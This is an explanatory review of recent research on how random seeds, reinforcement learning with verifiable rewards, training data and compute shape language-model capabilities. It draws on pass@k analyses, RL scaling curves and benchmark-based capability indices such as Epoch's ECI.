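In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add, using 200 random seeds at each model size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers, others mostly failed, and few scored in between. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but the most common score jumped.

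Suppose, for example, that a run either learns a skill completely and scores 100 or fails and scores 0, and that larger models are more likely to learn it.

| Model size (millions of parameters) | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Most common score | One developer's runs | Another developer's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 25% | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
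| 40 | 40% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 60% | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 160 | 75% | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 320 | 90% | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but no single run scores 40 or 60. The first developer, who trains one model at each size, would conclude that the skill appears suddenly at 80 million parameters. The second developer uses the same recipe and sees the skill appear at 20 million, disappear at 40 million and return at 80 million.

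If the runs are independent, a developer has about a 46% chance of seeing one clean jump and about a 54% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded. Two developers who each trained a 40-million-parameter model would get different results 48% of the time.

In the addition experiment, highly successful runs first appeared in networks with three layers, which suggests that a network still needs some minimum capacity to learn the method. But most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size could easily overestimate the minimum.

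Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the token that each model found hardest, which changes smoothly as a model improves, and the runs still fell into two groups. All-or-nothing scoring, which some researchers think causes sudden jumps, therefore doesn't explain the split. Under such scoring, one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong, so a model can improve a great deal before its score moves.

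Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, an existing model with half a billion parameters. They replaced parts of its final layers with random numbers and trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark. They did this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all the runs scored about 25% or better.

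The runs' overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster, but their MMLU results split in two. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Most of the split therefore came from whether a model had relearned how to give a valid answer, not from how much it knew. This makes the split weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning than the benchmark's name might suggest.

Another experiment led to different end states. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two different rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main one. Both turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", but only the second forms the correct question from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

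Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule, so size alone did not determine which rule a model learned. Training on a larger share of sentences with nested clauses made the correct rule more likely, though some runs still learned the wrong one.

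### How a skill can appear suddenly

A transformer contains many attention heads, which set how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes the current one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) linked random jumps in ability to changes in these heads. The study used Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

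In one task, the model saw a sequence, then the same sequence again without its last token, and had to supply that token. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded, but some smaller models never did. The skill appeared at different training steps for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Within a run, the probability of the correct token typically stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same time, some attention heads stopped spreading their weight over the whole sequence, and one focused on the previous token and another on the token to be copied.

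The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the jump, so Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could already do most of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

They chose those 16 heads because each had helped on the prompt being tested, so part of the effect may be specific to that prompt. When they repeated the search on other prompts for the copying task, the lists of heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. The models used some of the same heads across prompts, but many differed.

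An artificial task made the mechanism clearer. The network was given 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on three of the originals. It learned the outputs in sudden steps, in an order that varied between random seeds. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct digits, the long waits before each step disappeared. All 16 outputs required the same kind of calculation on the same number of digits, so they differed too little in difficulty to produce a common order, much as with the artificial pictures.

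The sudden arrival of skills fits the quantization model's idea that skills are separate, but it also means that a skill's frequency can't fully determine when a given run learns it. Earlier training can also change the timing. In a test with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues first trained models on artificial sequences with no language. The models then tended to be quicker to learn to repeat a phrase from earlier in the text, but were not consistently quicker to learn to continue a numbered list. Runs vary so much that four seeds are too few to measure this effect well.

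### Stable averages and unstable answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmark scores mostly don't vary widely between runs, which may seem surprising if individual skills depend so much on chance. The collection contains 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting numbers and how the training text was shuffled and grouped.

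Scores improved at similar times across seeds, and runs of the same size reached similar final accuracy. The only two outliers were runs with 410 million parameters whose loss spiked suddenly. Statistics on the models' internal numbers showed these two runs diverging from the others long before their scores fell. This wasn't much use as an early warning, though, because van der Wal and colleagues needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final results reliably.

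Agreement on individual questions was much lower. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 63% of questions, compared with 25% by chance.

Training runs can get similar average scores while learning different skills. Suppose a benchmark tests 100 separate skills and each run has a 40% chance of learning each one. Most runs would learn between 35 and 45 skills, so their scores would be similar, but any two runs would differ on about 48 skills. Actual runs should agree more than this because real skills depend on one another and vary in difficulty, but their average scores can still be similar when their skills differ.

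Similar overall scores are therefore weak evidence that two companies' models have the same abilities. A difference on one narrow task is also weak evidence that the models' training regimes differ in any important way, because two runs of the same regime can differ by as much.

### Data, architecture and tokenizer

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training data affects the relationship between training loss and task loss far more than architecture does. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from published models and others from their own models with roughly 400 million parameters. They changed one factor at a time, trained again, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve as the old ones.

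The size of the effect is clearest when models differ in only one respect. The table below gives results for Llama, a transformer, and Mamba after each had trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains a broader range of web text, and The Pile mixes varied sources. Lower numbers are better, and the task columns show loss on the correct answers. PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge.

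| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | MMLU | PIQA | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 3.73 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 4.14 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |

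Changing the architecture moved the average over the five benchmarks by at most 0.16. Changing the data from FineWeb-Edu to C4 moved it by 0.87 for Mamba, although the loss on general text barely changed. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on MMLU, while models trained on C4 did slightly better on PIQA. This pattern fits the contingent reading better than the idea of a single ability that rises or falls as a whole.

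The tokenizer had only a minor effect on the relationship once the researchers corrected for differences in token length. Some published models did lie off the expected curve, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is due to how those models link their input and output layers rather than their tokenizers. Model size, the length of text a model could process at once, and the optimiser settings they tested had almost no effect on the relationship. These factors can still change how quickly a model's loss falls, but they don't much change what a given loss implies.

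A model's loss on the correct answer can fall without its accuracy improving. One of the Mamba models never did better than chance on a difficult science benchmark, though its loss there kept falling. Some of the gap on MMLU may therefore reflect familiarity with textbook language rather than a greater ability to choose the right answer.

These findings are compatible with both the common order that Liu and colleagues found and the ranking by Mao and colleagues, who found that architecture mattered most when every network learned from the same pictures. Almost any large collection of text contains enough examples to teach copying and plurals, so models could learn those skills in a similar order whichever collection they train on, while knowledge of physics or law depends more on what developers include.

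### From small models to frontier systems

Most of the models in these experiments are tiny. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion in 2022, about 170 times as many. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models on about 8 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion in the first stage of Olmo 3. Liu and colleagues went up to 13 billion parameters, but they compared existing models that differed in several ways, so they couldn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

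Larger models learned skills more reliably in several of these studies, so chance probably matters less at the frontier for skills like copying a sequence or adding long numbers. It may still matter for the hardest things a frontier model can do. If every skill has a range of model sizes at which learning it depends on chance, then making models larger makes old skills reliable and brings new ones into that range. Experiments on small models can't settle this, because small models never learn the skills that are hard for frontier models.

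Direct evidence would require several large training runs that differ only in their random seed. The largest such set that van der Wal and colleagues described in 2025 has ten models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens. Its intermediate checkpoints were not public at the time. Without repeated runs of frontier models, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between two companies' models comes from their methods and how much from chance.

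The tasks are also narrow. Repeating a phrase or forming a question takes a single short answer, whereas an agent that writes software has to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them over many steps. A small chance of failure at each step could add up to large differences between runs, or the ability to recover could cancel most of them out. None of these experiments measured either effect, and none included reinforcement learning, which trains models on this kind of multi-step work.

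## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) strengthens a model's own successful attempts, so it has to start from things the model already does at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about how far beyond these it can take the model. If RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, pretraining largely determines what a model can eventually do, and two companies with similar base models should end up with similar reasoning models. The faster progress of reasoning models would then be using up a stock of hidden ability that only better pretraining could replenish. If RLVR adds abilities, models can develop different ones after pretraining, depending on which tasks each company rewards.

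### What pass@k measures

Researchers test whether a base model already has an ability by letting it attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a benchmark, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

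| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts because it can still solve both problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a similar two-problem case to show how such crossovers arise. A crossover on a real benchmark means that the trained model now fails on some problems that the base model can solve. The trained model may also have learned to solve problems that the base model can't, but too few to offset the losses.

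### The evidence that training only brings out what is there

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossover in almost all its tests. For mathematics, it compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion with RLVR-trained versions that other teams had released. The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on all six benchmarks, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Code and visual mathematics problems showed the same pattern.

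In one of the paper's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The choice among six reinforcement-learning algorithms made little difference. On test problems similar to the training set, the trained models' pass@1 stayed about 43 points below the base model's pass@256, so even after training, the models could not reliably do most of what the base model could do occasionally. Part of the lost coverage came from the trained models giving less varied answers, but making their sampling more random recovered only some of it.

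Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the written-out reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The distilled model clearly beat its base model across the whole range of k. They concluded that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR stays within the limits of the base model. The comparison isn't controlled, because different teams made the models with different data and amounts of training. But we have good reason to expect the difference, because a distilled model learns from solutions that it might never have produced itself.

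A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so these problems were not close to the limit of its ability.

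*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the lost coverage as a fixable flaw in current methods. It tests a fix that keeps the trained model close to its base model's behaviour on some problems. The fix preserves solutions the base model already had but doesn't find new ones.

### How much of the crossover is guessing

A model given a thousand attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, offers four options per question, so random guessing would score 99% with 16 attempts (k = 16).

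Language models don't guess evenly among possible answers, but lucky guesses can still distort pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that at large k the measure doesn't separate ability from chance when only a few answers are possible. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 for much the same reason.

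Yue and colleagues were aware of this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, they found valid reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six.

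In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked far more answers and reached a different conclusion. They used another language model as a judge and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On ordinary pass@k, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead up to k = 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

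Wen and colleagues argue that sound reasoning is more likely to produce a right answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly favours sound reasoning. For example, if sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%, training will strengthen sound attempts more often. It will also strengthen the flawed attempts that happen to succeed. They saw this in their own run, where after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of its reasoning was still wrong.

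The weak point of this study is its judge, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that may favor reasoning like its own. Wen and colleagues ran each check several times, and the gap remained even when every check had to agree. Reading the reasoning by hand is more reliable, but half a dozen contest problems are too few to rule out the gap Wen and colleagues found.

Code mostly avoids the problem of lucky guesses, because a program rarely passes every test by chance. This makes the crossover that Yue and colleagues found in code hard to dismiss. But Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a 2025 project that reported gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024 and a lasting lead on recent coding problems. Guessing inflates base models' scores on some benchmarks, but it can't explain why coding results differ between studies.

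### Problems the base model almost never solves

*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) made the main argument on the other side, that longer training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ProRL training run as about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip). The model had only 1.5 billion parameters but rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks, and it used solution strategies that its base model had not shown. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team also acknowledged some loss of coverage, as measured by pass@k.

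*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* offers some evidence that longer training helps. Short training mostly taught the model to put answers in the required format. When the researchers restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when marking ignored format.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed comparisons so far, suggests that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones depends on the task. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, then gave each model 1,024 attempts per test problem. CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems, and BoxNet is a task from a collection of automatically generated reasoning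 puzzles.

| Benchmark | Base, k = 1 | Base, k = 1,024 | Maths training, k = 1 | Maths training, k = 1,024 | Maths and code, k = 1 | Maths and code, k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 97.8 | 87.1 | 96.6 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 90.0 | 33.5 | 83.3 | 44.4 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 76.7 | 24.0 | 83.3 | 31.2 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 63.1 | 25.8 | 63.7 | 31.6 | 60.5 |
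| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 98.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 34.0 | 9.9 | 51.0 | 11.2 | 67.0 |

Training raised pass@1 in every case, but many of the differences at k = 1,024 are tiny. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so the fall from 90.0% to 83.3% is two problems, and so is the rise from 76.7% to 83.3%. The GPQA-Diamond scores at k = 1,024 are weak evidence of scientific ability, since random guessing would also reach 100%. A model that consistently picks one option will score lower at large k than one that varies its answers.

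On BoxNet, by contrast, the base model's low score after 1,024 attempts suggests that guessing rarely works, and training nearly doubled the score in one case. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems, and its BoxNet score at k = 1,024 also rose, from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1 fell slightly.

Even a higher pass@1,024 after training doesn't prove that training created an ability from nothing. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1,024, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 1,024 attempts, is about 10%. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, pass@1,024 rises to nearly 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified mathematical model, where a system first picks a strategy and then carries it out.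 In that model, training can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often the system picks strategies it already has.

They also compared the strategies used on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had not used on that question. On one coding problem, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster binary search. With only 16 attempts, though, a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from the sample 44% of the time.

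The dispute is partly about what it means for a base model to have an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write anything. For a forecast, it matters more whether the base model would show the ability within a practical number of attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning added some ability on BoxNet and little or none on MATH500.

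Several controlled studies examine when reinforcement learning adds abilities and when it brings out existing ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks so that the researchers knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but still within the model's reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle that stopped learning in the path-finding experiment, which is that the model never solves the problems that most require new reasoning and so has no successes to learn from.

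Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes two reasons a model may score low. It may be unable to perform the individual steps of a solution, or it may be able to perform each step but almost never combine them. For instance, a model that can look up a date and subtract two numbers may still fail to work out someone's age. Qu expects reinforcement learning to work directly when the model sometimes produces full solutions. If the model lacks some of the steps, or has them all but almost never combines them, Qu expects it to need a different kind of help first. Qu examined the idea only in three small models on artificial tasks, but it explains why researchers using different base models could disagree.

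What a model learns also depends on the reward. In an experiment from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained to produce a particular film quotation, which it initially did about 0.5% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward failed to teach it. A reward for getting closer, measured by the number of single-character edits still needed, raised the success rate to nearly 50%. The task didn't test reasoning, and the model could already produce the quotation occasionally, but the experiment shows that two developers with the same base model and the same goal could end up with models of different abilities if they chose different rewards.

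### How pretraining shapes the gains

Pretraining could determine how quickly models improve even where reinforcement learning adds abilities. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, then trained a range of them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

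Models with lower pretraining loss performed better after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and performance was −0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and −0.99 after a large amount. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and gave 14 checkpoints the same later training.

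These results suggest that pretraining sets the path, since models that were stronger before reinforcement learning ended up stronger after it. But every model within each experiment had the same kind of data and the same rewards, so the results can't show what would happen if two developers rewarded different things.

The chess models also show why pass@1 can rise without a similar rise in pass@k. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. In the larger models, these effects roughly cancelled out in pass@16, which stayed nearly flat while pass@1 kept rising. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than extra reinforcement learning did.

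For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computing power to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. A developer with more computing power would therefore have reason to depart further from a path based on pretraining alone.

### How the gains grow with computing power

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how reinforcement learning improves as developers spend more on it. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. They fitted the results with a curve that levels off:

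R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the computing power spent, R(C) is the average pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the computing power needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and needs 1,000 GPU-hours to get halfway, with B equal to 1. It reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 3,000, 56% after 9,000 and 59% after 39,000. If B were 2, it would reach 56% after 3,000, but the ceiling would still be 60%.

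Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the model's performance up to 100,000. Three repeats of a smaller run put the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 2 points, so smaller differences between recipes may not be meaningful.

Different training recipes had different performance ceilings. Larger models, larger batches of problems and longer reasoning all raised the ceiling, although larger batches and longer reasoning slowed early progress. A mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its network for each token) surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A more precise calculation in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% because it removed small numerical differences between the software that wrote the answers and the software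 that updated the model. Running these two programs in parallel with less waiting mainly increased speed, as did most choices about how to average and scale the rewards.

But this division between ceiling and speed isn't fixed. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then removed them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Removing the precise calculation hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter model, though it hurt the larger one. A weakness in one part of the recipe seems to matter much less when the other parts are good. If companies arrive at good recipes, their ceilings may depend more on the model and the data than on the algorithm.

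The ceiling also describes average accuracy on problems like those in training, not pass@k, and it may not carry over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves to their first 200 training steps and continued training to step 350. The predictions held up for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly with the logarithm of compute, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

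### Whether training in one subject helps in others

The deep and contingent readings differ on whether training on mathematics should improve unrelated abilities. Cheng and colleagues tested their models on 18 benchmarks, and the table shows some of the results. The distilled models learned from 40,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the Qwen family.

| Benchmark | Qwen base | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Qwen, distilled | Gemma start | Gemma, maths | Gemma, distilled |
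|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
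| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

Mathematics training improved Qwen at code, planning and science, which is some evidence for a shared ability, but made it worse at using tools and following instructions. Training Gemma on the same problems made it worse at planning and science but better at using tools. Adding a small number of coding problems raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, from 33.1% to 46.2%, but made it a little worse at following instructions.

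Part of the difference between the families may come from their starting points. The Qwen model was a base model, while the Gemma model had already been through post-training and so had less to gain in general question-answering and planning. Each column also comes from a single trained model, so the smaller changes in the table may be due to chance.

The losses extend to behaviour that the training did not target. On a test of when models refuse requests, mathematics training lowered Qwen's accuracy from 74.0% to 66.3%. This shows that rewarding correct mathematics answers can affect how a model responds to quite different requests, though it isn't evidence about instrumental behaviour.

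Distillation produced the largest gain in mathematics and the largest losses elsewhere. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that works on the training problems and otherwise keeps the base model's preferences. Distillation strengthens only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated. A student should therefore do better when its teacher resembles it. This fits the results, in which the Qwen student improved at planning and science and the Gemma student got worse at both.

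Some of these lower scores probably don't reflect lost knowledge. Both distilled models scored zero on another science benchmark, though the Qwen one answered 56% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. A model trained to write very long solutions may run out of space or put its answer where the marking program doesn't check. Cheng and colleagues also cite 2025 experiments by Huan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects better than supervised fine-tuning did. Their own results show the same pattern on average, but with large exceptions in both directions.

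## What benchmark scores across models reveal about general ability

Outsiders can use published benchmark scores from hundreds of models to check whether a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. They rely on these comparisons because they can't retrain GPT-5 or Claude to see which of its abilities rise together.

It usually does. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. (In a shorter summary, Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 15.)

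A single underlying ability would explain this pattern, but so would several other things, including that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI, which rests on one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is its slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

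| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a large jump on one benchmark may reflect an ordinary gain in capability.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is stronger, which helps Epoch estimate how hard tests 1 and 3 are. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines 41 benchmarks.

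The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch does not use a model's release date, developer or computing power.

A single capability number per model accounts for benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that their formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The estimates were based on these same scores, so this was not a hard test. Some scores clearly didn't fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did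 worse.

Ho and colleagues chose a single dimension because it was the simplest starting point, and they say that real capabilities have more. A good fit can't show that one ability exists, because we would also expect one under the contingent reading. The choice of models matters too. Nearly all the models in the index are general-purpose models that companies built to do well on many tasks, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

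### Model families in a shared space

Another approach is to estimate from the scores how many dimensions are needed to describe them. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first component captures 80% of the variation, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table of scores.

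*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 open base models from 21 families. Models in a family share a recipe but differ in size, like the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation across benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and the first three captured about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmark scores. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third gave most weight to programming.

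Within each family, a model's position on the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

capability = a + b × log(compute)

The constants a and b differ between families. Suppose two families both gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but one scores 10 points higher at the same compute. That family needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same score as the other. Ruan and colleagues describe this as a difference in how efficiently families convert compute into capability.

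Using the shared dimensions and data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues also accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent benchmarks. The pattern they found in one group of models therefore held for a stronger model with a different and largely secret training recipe, as forecasts based on a common trajectory require.

But model families that share the same dimensions of capability could still gain abilities in a different order. The formula has a separate a and b for each component, so one family can gain more in programming for a given amount of compute while another gains more in general knowledge. The data included StarCoder, a model trained specifically on code. All the models in the data predate reasoning models, so the results can't show whether heavy reinforcement learning adds new dimensions.

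### The component that separates Claude from GPT

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI covered newer models and harder benchmarks. He used the data behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it again resembled a general average.

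He judged which components were real by comparing them with components from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce. He called the second "borderline significant", and the rest looked like noise.

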